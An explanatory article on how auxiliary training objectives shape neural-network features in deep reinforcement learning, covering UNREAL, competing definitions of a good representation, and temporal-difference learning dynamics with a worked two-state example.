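# How Auxiliary Training Objectives Shape Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning, and Why Theory Struggles to Describe It

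## How an auxiliary objective enters a deep reinforcement-learning agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent learns with a neural network, which lets it work from raw inputs such as the pixels of a video game. The network has to learn which properties of those inputs matter, but the reward often provides little information about them. If a maze gives a reward only at the exit, the network learns very little until the agent first reaches the exit by chance. Researchers therefore often train the network to predict other things as well, such as the next image, the network's own future internal features, or the running total of some invented reward. An auxiliary objective is a loss (a measure of error that training reduces)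 added to the main reinforcement-learning loss to shape what the network extracts from its inputs. Agents with such objectives often learn faster and score higher, though the reasons are much less settled.

### States, values and a two-state example

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a reward for each move, and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the current state holds everything that helps to predict what comes next. A policy π gives the probability π(a|x) that the agent takes action a in state x.

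The agent tries to maximise its return, the discounted sum of future rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The value function is the expected return from each state under the policy:

V^π(x) = E_π[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | the agent starts in x]

Once the policy is fixed, the actions can drop out of the picture. Averaging over them gives the transition matrix P^π, a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state:

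P^π(x′|x) = Σ_a π(a|x) P(x′|x, a)

Take two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "switch", which do exactly what their names suggest. A policy that stays with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1 gives

P = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.1, 0.9]]

where the first row holds the chances of going from A to A and from A to B. Let every step from A pay a reward of 1, let every step from B pay nothing, and let γ = 0.9.

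The value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Written for all states at once, this is the Bellman equation, V = R + γPV, where R lists the expected rewards. Its solution is V = (I − γP)^-1 R, where I is the identity matrix. In the example, V is 6.79 in A and 3.21 in B. The matrix (I − γP)^-1 is called the successor representation because its entries give the expected discounted time the agent spends in each state from each starting state. An agent that starts in A spends 6.79 discounted steps in A and 3.21 in B.

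An agent rarely knows P. Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates values from experience alone. After a move from x to x′ with reward r, the learner makes the update

V(x) ← V(x) + α[r + γV(x′) − V(x)]

where α is a small learning rate. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a target, and the target is the observed reward plus the discounted estimate at the next state. Suppose that all estimates start at zero, α is 0.1, and the agent stays in A twice running. The first update raises V(A) to 0.1. The second has the target 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.09 and raises V(A) to 0.199. The learner's own estimates have entered its targets, a practice that the field calls bootstrapping. Monte Carlo learning avoids it by waiting for the complete sum of observed rewards and moving the estimate towards that.

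Some agents learn a value Q(x, a) for each action a in each state x and favour the action with the highest estimate. Others train an output that gives the policy directly.

### Features, and what a head can express

A table with one entry per state is impractical when the states are images. A deep agent instead passes each observation through an encoder, which turns it into K numbers, the features φ(x). A head, a small output layer, then turns the features into a prediction. If the head is linear with weights w, the prediction is V(x) = φ(x)·w. Stacking the features of all the states gives a matrix Φ with one row per state and one column per feature, so that V = Φw. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) defines the agent's representation as this matrix, and most of the theory is about how Φ changes during training. In a real network, the designer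 chooses where the encoder ends. Machado's university course *CMPUT 628 Deep RL* lists three candidates: the last layer before the output, the point where the network splits into several heads, or no single place. The split is the natural choice for auxiliary objectives because all the predictions share the layers before it.

The column span of Φ is the set of all vectors Φw, which are the predictions a linear head can make from these features. If the two-state agent has a single feature that equals 1 in both states, the span contains only predictions that are equal in A and B. The true values, 6.79 and 3.21, lie outside it, and the closest prediction is 5 in both states. Adding a second feature, 1 in A and −1 in B, extends the span to every pair of values, so the head can express the true values exactly, as 5 × (1, 1) + 1.79 × (1, −1).

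Those two features are the eigenvectors of P. An eigenvector is a vector v that the matrix only rescales, so Pv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. Because P is a transition matrix, Pv gives the expected value of v one step later. The vector (1, 1) has eigenvalue 1 because a quantity that is the same everywhere stays the same. The vector (1, −1) has eigenvalue 0.8 because an agent in A, where v is 1, can expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 at the next step. After ten steps, only about a tenth of the contrast between A and B is left. Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are thus the patterns of the environment that fade slowly. The span of any set of eigenvectors is an invariant subspace, which means that P maps every vector in it to a vector in it.

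A matrix M also has singular vectors, which come in pairs of unit vectors u and v satisfying Mv = σu and Mᵀu = σv, where Mᵀ is the transpose of M and σ ≥ 0 is the singular value. The pairs with the largest σ give the best approximation of M by a matrix of lower rank. In the two-state example, the singular vectors are the eigenvectors scaled to unit length, because P is symmetric with positive eigenvalues. In most environments, P lacks these properties. If B led back to A half the time, the eigenvectors would be (1, 1) and (1, −5), which are not at right angles, whereas the u vectors are always at right angles to one another, as are the v vectors. Some auxiliary objectives lead to eigenvectors and others to singular vectors.

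With a network, a TD update becomes a gradient step on a squared error:

L_TD = ½(r + γ SG[φ(x′)·w] − φ(x)·w)²

SG is the stop-gradient. It treats the next-state prediction as a constant, so the step moves the current prediction towards the target. Without it, training could also reduce the error by moving the target towards the prediction. The stop-gradient complicates the theory because the update no longer follows the gradient of one fixed loss, and the value treated as constant has changed by the next step. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes the way predictive features emerge under such updates as poorly understood.

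### How an auxiliary loss reaches behaviour

An auxiliary objective adds another head to the same encoder. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the total loss as the main loss plus a weighted sum:

L = L_main + c₁L₁ + … + c_nL_n

Here L_main trains the value head, the policy head or both, each L_i is the loss of one auxiliary head, and the weights c_i set how much each one counts. (The survey reserves the name "auxiliary task" for predictions with a head of their own and uses "auxiliary loss" for anything optimised alongside the main objective.)

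Each loss in this sum contributes gradients only to the weights it depends on. The main head's weights appear only in L_main, and each auxiliary head's weights appear only in that head's own loss. The encoder's weights appear in every term, so their gradient is the sum of the contributions from all the losses. The agent uses the main head's output to choose actions, so an auxiliary loss can affect behaviour only by changing the encoder.

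Suppose the two-state example has a single feature, equal to 0.5 in both states, and a main head with weight 2, so that the estimated value of each state is 1. An auxiliary head with weight 1 predicts 0.5 in A, where its target is 1.5. A gradient step of size 0.1 on half the squared error moves the auxiliary weight to 1.05 and the feature in A to 0.6. The estimated value of A is now 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, although the calculation used no reward and the main head has not changed. The new estimate may be better or worse, depending on the true value of A. If the old estimate was right, the step has introduced an error that the main loss now has to correct.

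Current agents still follow this pattern. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) adds one head that predicts a templated text describing the agent's position, goal, current subgoal, last action and inventory. The policy never receives this text as input, and deleting the head after training would not change the agent's actions. The agent learned several grid-world tasks on which the same agent failed without the head. However, the labels come from the simulator and contain facts that the agent cannot observe directly, so part of the benefit may come from that extra information.

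### From Horde to UNREAL

The idea of learning many predictions at once predates its use for shaping features. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) proposed that an agent could store knowledge about the world as a large collection of value functions, most of them unrelated to reward. It defined a general value function by four choices: a policy, a reward-like signal to add up (now usually called a cumulant), a rule for when the sum ends, and a final value added at that point. The rule for ending generalises discounting, since discounting by a factor γ is equivalent to stopping with probability 1 − γ at each step. For example, if the signal is 1 for each move in a game and the final value is 0, the general value function predicts how many more moves the game will last.

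Sutton and colleagues ran Horde on a mobile robot with sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetic fields and nearby obstacles. Each prediction had its own learner and weights, but all the learners used the same hand-designed binary features. Horde had no trainable encoder to change these features, so learning one prediction could not improve the inputs to another.

Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, supplied the encoder. Their agent, UNREAL, started from A3C, an algorithm that trains a policy and a value function together, on a network with convolutional layers for images followed by a recurrent layer for memory. They added three losses:

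- Pixel control divides the image into a 20 × 20 grid and learns, for each cell, the action values of a policy that would change its pixels as much as possible.
- Reward prediction takes three recent frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. It branches off after the convolutional layers and serves only to shape features, so Jaderberg and colleagues could show it rewarding moments half the time without biasing the agent's value estimates.
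- Value replay trains the ordinary value function again on stored experience.

On 13 levels of Labyrinth, a first-person 3D environment, UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for plain A3C. It also reached A3C's best performance about ten times faster on average. On 57 Atari games, UNREAL's mean score was 880% of human performance and its median was 250%, so a few very high scores pull the mean up. The learning curves behind these figures average the three best runs from a search over training settings, though UNREAL was less sensitive to those settings than A3C.

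These results supported the use of auxiliary objectives in deep agents, but they do not isolate the effect of features. Value replay trains the main value head directly, so some of the gain may not have come through the encoder's auxiliary gradients. The choice of objective also mattered. On three maze levels, adding a loss for reconstructing the input image sped up early learning but lowered the final score below that of plain A3C. Predicting pixel changes did better, and learning to control them did best.

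### The conventional explanation and the questions it leaves

The usual explanation for such gains is that auxiliary objectives improve the representation, which makes the main task easier to learn. Lyle and Rowland call this a commonly held belief. In the lecture *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel (2021) argues that narrow objectives produce narrow representations, which generalise badly. Machado adds that an observation contains much more information than a reward, which takes only a few bits to encode.

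*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the strongest position, arguing that representation learning is the main reason some agents scale to many tasks, including agents whose success others had credited to planning. Its agent learns to predict its next features, the reward and the end of the episode, and uses these predictions only to train the encoder. It matched or beat Newt, a recent agent built around a learned model of the environment. But a baseline with no encoder also matched or beat Newt on the four groups of tasks where it was tested, so the comparison with Newt is weaker evidence for the claim than it seems. The agent's better results than this baseline on three of those four groups are stronger evidence.

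The network's wiring means that an auxiliary loss acts through the encoder, but this does not establish that the loss works by producing *better features*. Machado mentions that auxiliary losses may instead supply denser gradients early in training, or act as regularisation, which limits overfitting. Either could speed up learning even if the final features were no more useful than those of an ordinary agent.

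The explanation also does little to help researchers choose an objective. Echchahed and Castro note that there is no general guarantee that an auxiliary task will help the main one, and *Auxiliary task discovery through generate-and-test* (2022) states that it remains unclear what makes an auxiliary task good or bad. One proposed test is whether the auxiliary and main gradients point in the same direction, but nobody had thoroughly studied its reliability at the time.

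Good performance also does not reveal which features an agent needs. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks, identical except for their output heads, on the same maze. The network that learned action values (with the DQN algorithm) had similar features for places equivalent under the maze's symmetry, while the one that mainly optimised a policy (with PPO) had similar features for places with the same best action. Both solved the maze. An auxiliary objective could push the features towards either pattern, and the score on that maze would not show which was preferable.

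Testing the explanation requires knowing what a given objective does to Φ. Three families of objective are simple enough that theorists have worked this out, at least in small models like the two-state example. Random-cumulant objectives use Horde's general value functions but draw the signals at random. Self-prediction trains the encoder so that its present features predict its own future features. This requires no outside signal, but the encoder may learn features that are constant everywhere, since these are perfectly predictable. Distributional reinforcement learning uses the real reward, but the network predicts the whole probability distribution of the return rather than only the mean, as an ordinary value head does.

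## Competing definitions of a good representation

Researchers have no agreed definition of a good representation, and Lyle and Rowland write that it remains unclear how to formalise one. Echchahed and Castro collect properties that researchers have asked for. Features should hold enough information to support a good policy, but not so much that learning slows down. States with nearby features should have similar values, only a few features should be active at once, and irrelevant changes to the image should not change the features. These aims are useful, but they give no way to compare two sets of features when each does better on a different aim. Most of the theory uses one of five narrower definitions, all simple enough to work out by hand in the two-state example.

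### Expressing the true value function

The simplest definition requires the true value function to lie in the span of the features.

Whether a feature passes this test depends on the reward. If both states give a reward of 1, each has a value of 10, and the single feature (1, 1) expresses the value function exactly with a weight of 10. If A gives 1 and B gives −1, the values are 3.57 and −3.57. The best weight is then 0, so the feature captures none of the value function. The feature (1, −1) expresses this second value function exactly but captures none of the first.

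A representation can also pass trivially by using the value function itself as its only feature, with a weight of 1. Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, reject this solution because a representation should serve some broader goal. This solution is also fragile. With a reward of 1 in A, the feature is 6.79 in A and 3.21 in B. If the reward moves to B, the true values swap, but the best prediction from the old feature is 5.25 in A and 2.49 in B, which ranks the states in the wrong order. Even if the reward never changes, TD learning passes through intermediate estimates, and features that can express the final values may be unable to express those, as Lyle and Rowland point out.

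A stronger version asks the features to express the values of every policy. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning*, obtain such features by factorising the environment. Suppose that each state-action pair has features φ(x, a) such that, for some vectors μ(x′) and θ,

P(x′|x, a) = φ(x, a)·μ(x′) and r(x, a) = φ(x, a)·θ

Substituting both into the Bellman equation gives

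Q^π(x, a) = φ(x, a)·[θ + γ Σ_x′ μ(x′)V^π(x′)]

The bracket does not depend on x or a, so it is a weight vector, and it is the only part the policy affects. In the two-state example, three features are enough: whether the action leads to A, whether it leads to B, and whether the agent is in A now, which determines the reward. A factorisation of this kind always exists, but in a large environment it may need infinitely many features.

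### Low error over many rewards or policies

With fewer features than that, some error is unavoidable. Under the second definition, a good representation keeps this error small across a range of value functions. One option is to fix the policy and average over unknown rewards. If the rewards in A and B are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, the reward contains on average as much of the pattern (1, 1) as of (1, −1). The value function multiplies the first pattern by 10 and the second by 3.57. Leaving out (1, 1) therefore produces 7.84 times as much squared error as leaving out (1, −1), so an agent allowed one feature should choose (1, 1).

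If A's reward tends to be positive when B's is negative, however, the pattern (1, −1) could have more than 7.84 times the variance of (1, 1), and the ranking would reverse. Any ranking of features that ignores the actual reward depends on a similar assumption about which rewards will occur. Using the worst case instead of the average still requires someone to choose the set of possible rewards.

Bellemare and colleagues fix the reward and vary the policy. Their representation error is the squared error for the policy that the features serve worst:

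L(Φ) = max_π min_w ‖Φw − V^π‖²

There are infinitely many policies, but Bellemare and colleagues proved that the maximum is determined by a small subset of their value functions, which they call adversarial value functions. Each one maximises a weighted sum Σ_x δ(x)V^π(x) over policies. The weights δ(x) can be negative, which favours policies with low expected return from those states. With N states, there are at most 2^N adversarial value functions.

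In the two-state example with a reward of 1 in A, the four value functions, written as (V(A), V(B)), are (10, 9), (10, 0), (5.26, 4.74) and (1, 0). The second belongs to the policy of always staying in the same state, which maximises V(A) − V(B). The best single feature is (1, 0.45), whose worst squared error across the four is 16.8. Using the optimal policy's value function, (10, 9), as the feature raises that error to 44.8.

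A lower L(Φ) gives a stronger performance guarantee for least-squares policy iteration, which alternates between estimating the current policy's values and switching to the actions that look best. If states are sampled uniformly, the squared gap between the policies it eventually reaches and the optimal one is at most L(Φ) times a constant that depends on the environment.

Minimising L(Φ) directly is impractical because finding the adversarial value function is NP-hard even for one choice of weights. Bellemare and colleagues therefore replaced the maximum with an average over a chosen collection of value functions, which is close to what an ordinary auxiliary loss does. The best features are then the collection's principal components, the directions in which its members are largest on average.

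The learned features depend heavily on which value functions the network is trained to predict. In a 104-state grid of four rooms, a network trained on 1,000 approximate adversarial value functions learned features that followed the layout of the rooms. Training on the values of 1,000 random deterministic policies gave much poorer features, because almost all of those policies avoid the goal. Training on a single policy's value function gave features that resembled that function or its negative, and an agent using them failed to learn a good policy even with more features.

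### Learning from few samples

Low approximation error means that good weights exist, but an agent has to estimate them from limited data. Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measure how well features spread information between states by their effective dimension:

d_eff(Φ) = N max_x ‖Π e_x‖²

Here e_x is the vector that is 1 in state x and 0 elsewhere, and Π projects a vector onto the span of Φ. The norm is large if the features can represent a function concentrated on x, in which case samples from other states reveal little about x. The effective dimension lies between the rank of Φ and the number of states N. In the two-state example, the feature (1, 1) has effective dimension 1, and a sample from either state helps determine its weight. The feature (1, 0) has effective dimension 2, and a sample from B gives no information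 about its weight.

Le Lan and colleagues assume that the learner sees n states drawn uniformly at random, each with a complete Monte Carlo return, and fits the weights by least squares. If n is at least 8 d_eff log(6K/p), where K is the number of features, then with probability 1 − p the excess squared error is at most

E + C₁(d_eff/n)E + C₂σ²K/n + C₃(d_eff/n²)M

E is the mean squared error of the best possible weights, M is their largest squared error in any state, σ² measures the noise in the returns, and the constants depend only on p. The bound is more useful as a guide to scaling than as a numerical prediction, because C₁ exceeds 1,500 at 95% confidence.

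The scaling matched experiments. Le Lan and colleagues compared a 20 × 20 grid with a torus, the same grid with opposite edges joined. In both, the features were the leading singular vectors of the successor representation. The singular values were almost identical, so approximation error alone would suggest little difference. But the effective dimension stayed close to K on the torus and rose well above it on the grid, and with 300 samples the torus features generalised significantly better.

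The evidence from deep agents is weaker. Among five agents tested on 60 Atari games, the higher an agent's score, the lower its effective dimension. Le Lan and colleagues then trained an agent on a fixed dataset with an added loss that penalises large feature vectors, and its scores rose on 17 games. But the loss also stopped the rank of the features from falling, so the gain may have come from greater expressiveness instead of better generalisation.

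### Nearly exact features can still be insufficient

That bound concerns estimating the values of one fixed policy. Finding a good policy can be far harder, as Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved. They consider tasks that last H steps, with two actions and a total reward between 0 and 1. The agent receives K features that can express the action values of every policy to within an error ε, using separate weights for each step. For some such tasks, any algorithm that comes within ½ of the optimal reward with probability 0.9 needs a number of trajectories of order

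min{N, 2^H, exp(Kε²/16)}

This grows exponentially with H when ε is at least of order √(H/K), provided N is also exponentially large. The result holds even if every transition is deterministic and the agent knows them all in advance.

The proof uses a binary tree in which only one leaf has a reward, of 1. An agent that does not know which leaf holds the reward has to try a large share of the leaves, and their number doubles with each level. Du and colleagues give every state a random unit vector as its features. In high dimensions, such vectors are nearly orthogonal. At each level, the head can therefore use the vector of the state on the path to the reward as its weights, so that it predicts about 1 for that state and within ε of 0 for the rest. These weights are accurate, but the agent can identify them only after finding the reward.

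The negative result depends on the size of the error, ε. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) gives an algorithm that comes within about ε√K/(1 − γ)² of the optimal policy. The number of samples it needs grows only polynomially, provided it has a simulator that can start in any state. Features are therefore useful when ε is small compared with 1/√K, and the hard tasks behind the negative result lie outside that range.

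Features that express the optimal action values exactly allow efficient learning in some settings but not all. Du and colleagues cite an earlier proof that they do so in deterministic environments, but leave the general case open. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020) later established exponential lower bounds for the general case too. All these lower bounds concern the hardest tasks that satisfy the assumptions, so they rule out a general guarantee, but a typical video game need not resemble a hard task such as a tree with one rewarded leaf.

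### Stable temporal-difference learning

The sampling results also leave out a problem specific to bootstrapping, which is that TD learning can diverge. Ghosh and Bellemare (2020), in *Representations for Stable Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, call features stable if, for some step size, the expected TD updates converge from any starting weights. This happens exactly when every eigenvalue of

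Φᵀ D(I − γP^π)Φ

has a positive real part, where D is a diagonal matrix holding each state's share of the training data. The reward does not appear. Features are always stable if the data match how often the policy visits each state in the long run. Trouble can arise when the data come from elsewhere, for example from an older policy.

Suppose the two-state agent has the single feature (1, 3) and 99% of its data come from A. With weight w, it predicts w in A. Ignoring the reward, the TD target there is 0.9 × (0.9w + 0.1 × 3w) = 1.08w, so each update in A pushes the weight further from zero. Updates in B push it back, but they are too rare to stop it from growing without limit. With equal data from both states, the same feature would be stable. The feature (1, 1) is stable in either case because its target, 0.9w, is closer to zero than its prediction, w.

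Ghosh and Bellemare proved that features spanning an invariant subspace are always stable if they are also orthogonal, meaning uncorrelated and equally scaled under the training data. Orthogonality matters because one set of features can converge while another with the same span diverges. The leading singular vectors have low approximation error but are not guaranteed to be stable. In the four-room grid, the leading singular vectors of the successor representation were unstable for most small numbers of features. Orthogonal features built from the leading eigenvectors were stable, but estimating them took about ten times as much data.

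Stability does not imply accuracy. If the rewards are (1, −1) and the data are balanced, TD learning on the feature (1, 1) converges to a useless weight of 0. The analysis also assumes that the features and the policy are fixed, whereas a deep agent changes both as it learns.

### Merging states that behave alike

The last definition concerns which states share features. If A had two versions that differed only in the colour of the walls, a good encoder could give both the same features, because wall colour is irrelevant to the agent's task.

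In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) call an encoder a self-predictive abstraction if, for every action, the current features determine both the expected reward and the probability distribution of the next features. They show that this is equivalent to an older idea called bisimulation, in which two states may share features only if every action gives them the same expected reward and the same distribution over next features. The condition on next features is too weak on its own, since constant features satisfy it.

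An encoder that meets both conditions preserves the optimal action values. An encoder can also preserve those values without meeting both conditions, because two states can have equal optimal values but quite different futures. An even weaker requirement is that states with the same features share a best action, which resembles the pattern that Halvagal and colleagues found in their PPO network.

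These conditions forbid harmful merging but do not require any merging. An encoder that copies the whole observation meets them, so a designer who wants compression must also require the coarsest encoder that does. Which states can share features again depends on the reward. A and B can share them if both give a reward of 1, but not if only A does. The conditions also do not restrict how the features are arranged. The feature (1, 0) meets them because it distinguishes A from B, but a linear head on it can only predict 0 in B.

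The five definitions disagree even about single features. For the two-state example with a reward of 1 in A, the results are:

| Feature (A, B) | Squared error on V | Worst squared error over policies | Effective dimension | TD with 99% of data from A | Keeps A and B apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 6.4 | 50 | 1 | converges | no |
| (1, −1) | 50 | 180.5 | 1 | converges | yes |
| (6.79, 3.21), the value function | 0 | 18.3 | 1.63 | converges | yes |
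| (1, 0.45) | 0.02 | 16.8 | 1.66 | converges | yes |
| (1, 3) | 29.4 | 90 | 1.8 | diverges | yes |

### Why the span does not settle how a network generalises

Many theorems about auxiliary objectives identify the span of Φ after training. This span determines what a linear head could predict in the states included in Φ. But a deep agent constantly encounters new images, and its predictions for them depend on how the encoder generalizes, which can differ even between encoders that agree on every training image.

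The span can be uninformative even on the training images. If an encoder has 512 features and the agent has seen 500 images whose feature vectors are linearly independent, a linear head can fit any values on those images. Random features could therefore fit them as well as trained ones. The span is even less informative with a nonlinear head, which can express value functions outside it.

Training also works differently in a network. In the simplified models, each row of Φ can move independently. The gradient step in the earlier example raised the feature in A from 0.5 to 0.6 and left B's unchanged. In a real encoder, both features depend on the same weights, so the step would usually change B's too, by an amount that depends on the architecture and on how similar the two images are. Lyle and Rowland acknowledge that their model leaves out this influence of the architecture, as well as the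 noise from training on small batches and the fact that some states are visited more often than others.

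## What temporal-difference learning alone does to the features

An agent without auxiliary objectives still learns features, because the TD loss trains its encoder as well as its head. These features are the baseline for judging any auxiliary objective. To study them, Lyle and Rowland analyze a simpler learner that has only a table of values.

### How the error shrinks in a table

If the updates are small and every state receives equally many, TD learning on average follows the differential equation

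∂_t V_t = R + γPV_t − V_t

Here t measures training time, and P is short for P^π. The right-hand side is the target minus the current estimate. Since R = (I − γP)V^π by the Bellman equation, the error V_t − V^π changes at the rate −(I − γP)(V_t − V^π). The solution is

V_t = exp(−t(I − γP))(V_0 − V^π) + V^π

The matrix exponential multiplies an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue λ by the number exp(−t(1 − γλ)). If P has a full set of real eigenvectors U_i, the initial error is some combination Σ a_i U_i of them, and

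V_t − V^π = Σ_i a_i exp(−t(1 − γλ_i)) U_i

Every term shrinks, but those with the largest eigenvalues shrink most slowly and so come to dominate the error that remains.

In the two-state example, the pattern (1, 1) decays at the rate 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the pattern (1, −1) at the rate 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. Suppose the initial estimate is too high by 1 in A and correct in B. This error, (1, 0), is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). At t = 10, the two halves have shrunk from 0.5 to 0.184 and 0.030, so the estimate is too high by about 0.21 in A and 0.15 in B. The total error is smaller, but B's estimate, which was correct at the start, is now wrong.

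The cause is bootstrapping. If the estimates for A and B are both too high by 1, their targets are too high by 0.9, so the update acts only on the gap of 0.1 between estimate and target. If A's estimate is too high by 1 and B's is too low by 1, the errors partly cancel in the targets, so A's target is too high by only 0.72 and the gap is 0.28.

Lyle and Rowland proved that the direction of the error approaches the leading eigenvector whenever the initial error has some component along it, which is true of almost all starting points. They also considered K value estimates with different starting points, whose errors together come to span the same space as the first K eigenvectors. Their paper ranks eigenvalues by absolute value, but the formula requires ranking them by signed value, as Lyle (2022) does in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*. A pattern with an eigenvalue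 of −0.9 decays at the rate 1.81, faster than any pattern with a positive eigenvalue, even though its eigenvalue is large in absolute value.

If the environment gives no reward, V^π is zero and the error equals the estimate. An agent that starts with the arbitrary values (1, 0) will have the values (0.21, 0.15) at t = 10, and their similarity reflects how A and B are connected. Lyle and Rowland conclude that TD learning picks up information about the environment's transitions even without reward. This information is limited because the leading eigenvector is the same constant vector in every environment, so only the later eigenvectors distinguish one environment from another. It is also temporary, since all the estimates eventually decay to zero.

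### Monte Carlo learning keeps the direction of the error

The Monte Carlo target is the observed return, whose average is V^π whatever the current estimates are, so the equation is

∂_t V_t = V^π − V_t

and its solution is

V_t = e^−t(V_0 − V^π) + V^π

One factor, e^−t, multiplies the whole error. The estimate therefore moves in a straight line from V_0 to V^π, and the error in B stays at zero throughout:

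| Training time t | TD error (A, B) | Monte Carlo error (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0.83, 0.07) | (0.37, 0) |
| 5 | (0.43, 0.18) | (0.007, 0) |
| 10 | (0.21, 0.15) | (0.00005, 0) |
| 20 | (0.070, 0.066) | (0.000000002, 0) |

Monte Carlo learning looks far faster in the table, but the equations describe average updates and leave out the noise in the returns, which is often large. The direction of the error matters more here than the speed. Both methods end at the same values, but P shapes only the TD estimates along the way.

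n-step TD learning falls between one-step TD and Monte Carlo learning. It adds up n observed rewards before it bootstraps, and its error decays as exp(−t(I − (γP)^n)). With n = 10, the rates in the two-state example are 0.65 and 0.96, much closer together than the one-step rates of 0.1 and 0.28. As n grows, both rates approach 1, the rate for Monte Carlo learning.

### When the features and the head learn together

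A deep agent has no table. Its estimate is Φw, and training changes both factors. Let δ be the vector of expected TD errors, one per state:

δ = R + γPΦw − Φw

Lyle and Rowland take the gradient of the squared TD error with a stop-gradient on the next-state prediction, which gives two coupled equations:

∂_t Φ = α δwᵀ

∂_t w = β Φᵀδ

Here α and β are the learning rates of the encoder and the head. By the first equation, the features of state x move in the direction of w if the value estimate for x is too low and in the opposite direction if it is too high. With a single head, the features of all states therefore move along the same line at any given moment. By the second equation, the weights increase on features that tend to be large where the estimate is too low.

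The two equations together determine how the value estimate changes:

∂_t V = (α‖w‖²I + βΦΦᵀ)δ

If the values were stored in a table, the right-hand side would be δ alone. One part of the extra factor treats all states alike, and another spreads each state's error to states with similar features.

This factor is also why the equations have no simple general solution. If w were fixed, the first equation would be linear in Φ, and if Φ were fixed, the second would be linear in w, so either could be solved with a matrix exponential, as in the table. When both change, the equations contain products such as Φwwᵀ, and how fast an error shrinks depends on the current features and weights. The solution no longer splits into eigenvectors that decay independently. Lyle and Rowland go further only by fixing the head weights and letting the number of heads grow without limit, which makes the equation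 for Φ linear again.

### Why features can stop changing when rewards are rare

In the first equation, the head's weights w multiply everything, so the features stop changing if w reaches zero. Lyle and Rowland point out that this can easily happen when rewards are sparse. An agent that has seen no reward should predict zero everywhere, and one way to do so is to shrink w.

Suppose the two-state agent has the single feature (1, 0), a head weight of 0.1, equal learning rates and no reward. The weight decays to zero, which makes the predictions perfect, but by then the feature has moved only to about (0.995, 0.002), barely closer to (1, 1), the pattern that dominated the error in the table. If a reward then appears in B, the weight initially grows several hundred times more slowly than it would for the same reward in A, because the feature is almost zero in B.

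The outcome depends on the starting point. With an initial weight of 2, the feature shrinks to zero instead, and the weight settles near 1.73. The feature lines up with (1, 1) as it shrinks, but once it reaches zero it carries no information. In both cases, the agent learns the correct prediction without learning a useful feature.

Lyle and Rowland simulated the equations in a four-room grid with 105 states, ten features and no reward. With a single head, the features changed little.

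A prediction of zero does not always prevent feature learning. Li and colleagues analyse two-layer networks whose hidden units start in pairs, with identical input weights and opposite head weights. Each pair cancels, so the initial prediction is zero. The head weights themselves are nonzero, so the hidden units can respond as soon as a target carries a signal. In the tasks they construct, the expected target is a constant plus an unknown quadratic function of a d-dimensional observation. They prove that one TD step on the whole network predicts the target better than the same step on the head alone, and that the full step's response to the quadratic part is 2(d + 1) times as large.

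The learned features can also spread to parts of a task that have no reward. Li and colleagues divide each task into stages, with a separate network for each. Once the network for a later stage has learned something, its predictions can serve as informative targets for an earlier stage, even while still inaccurate. This result is more encouraging than the two-state example, and it concerns actual gradient steps on a nonlinear network. But it assumes that the target's quadratic part is strong enough, which excludes the case where the agent has found no reward.

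### Reversible environments

Without solving the coupled equations, one can still ask whether training improves the predictions. Tang and Munos (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, proved that it does if the environment is reversible under the agent's policy. Reversible means that, in the long run, the agent moves from x to x′ as often as from x′ to x:

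d(x)P(x′|x) = d(x′)P(x|x′)

where d(x) is the share of time the agent spends in x. A random walk on a graph with two-way connections is reversible. So is every two-state example in which the agent keeps visiting both states, since it has to return to A as often as it leaves. An agent that goes round three states in a fixed order is not.

The theorem also assumes a fixed policy, infinitely small steps and training states that occur in the proportions d(x). With these proportions again in the diagonal matrix D, Tang and Munos measure the error by

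E = ½(Φw − V^π)ᵀ D(I − γP)(Φw − V^π)

which is zero when the predictions are exact and positive otherwise. They proved that E falls for as long as the features or weights are still changing.

The proof compares TD learning with gradient descent on E. TD learning changes the weights in the direction −ΦᵀAe, where A = D(I − γP) and e = Φw − V^π is the error. Gradient descent would change them in the direction −½Φᵀ(A + Aᵀ)e. Reversibility makes A symmetric, so the two directions are equal. The same is true of the updates to Φ, so TD learning is gradient descent on E, and E never increases.

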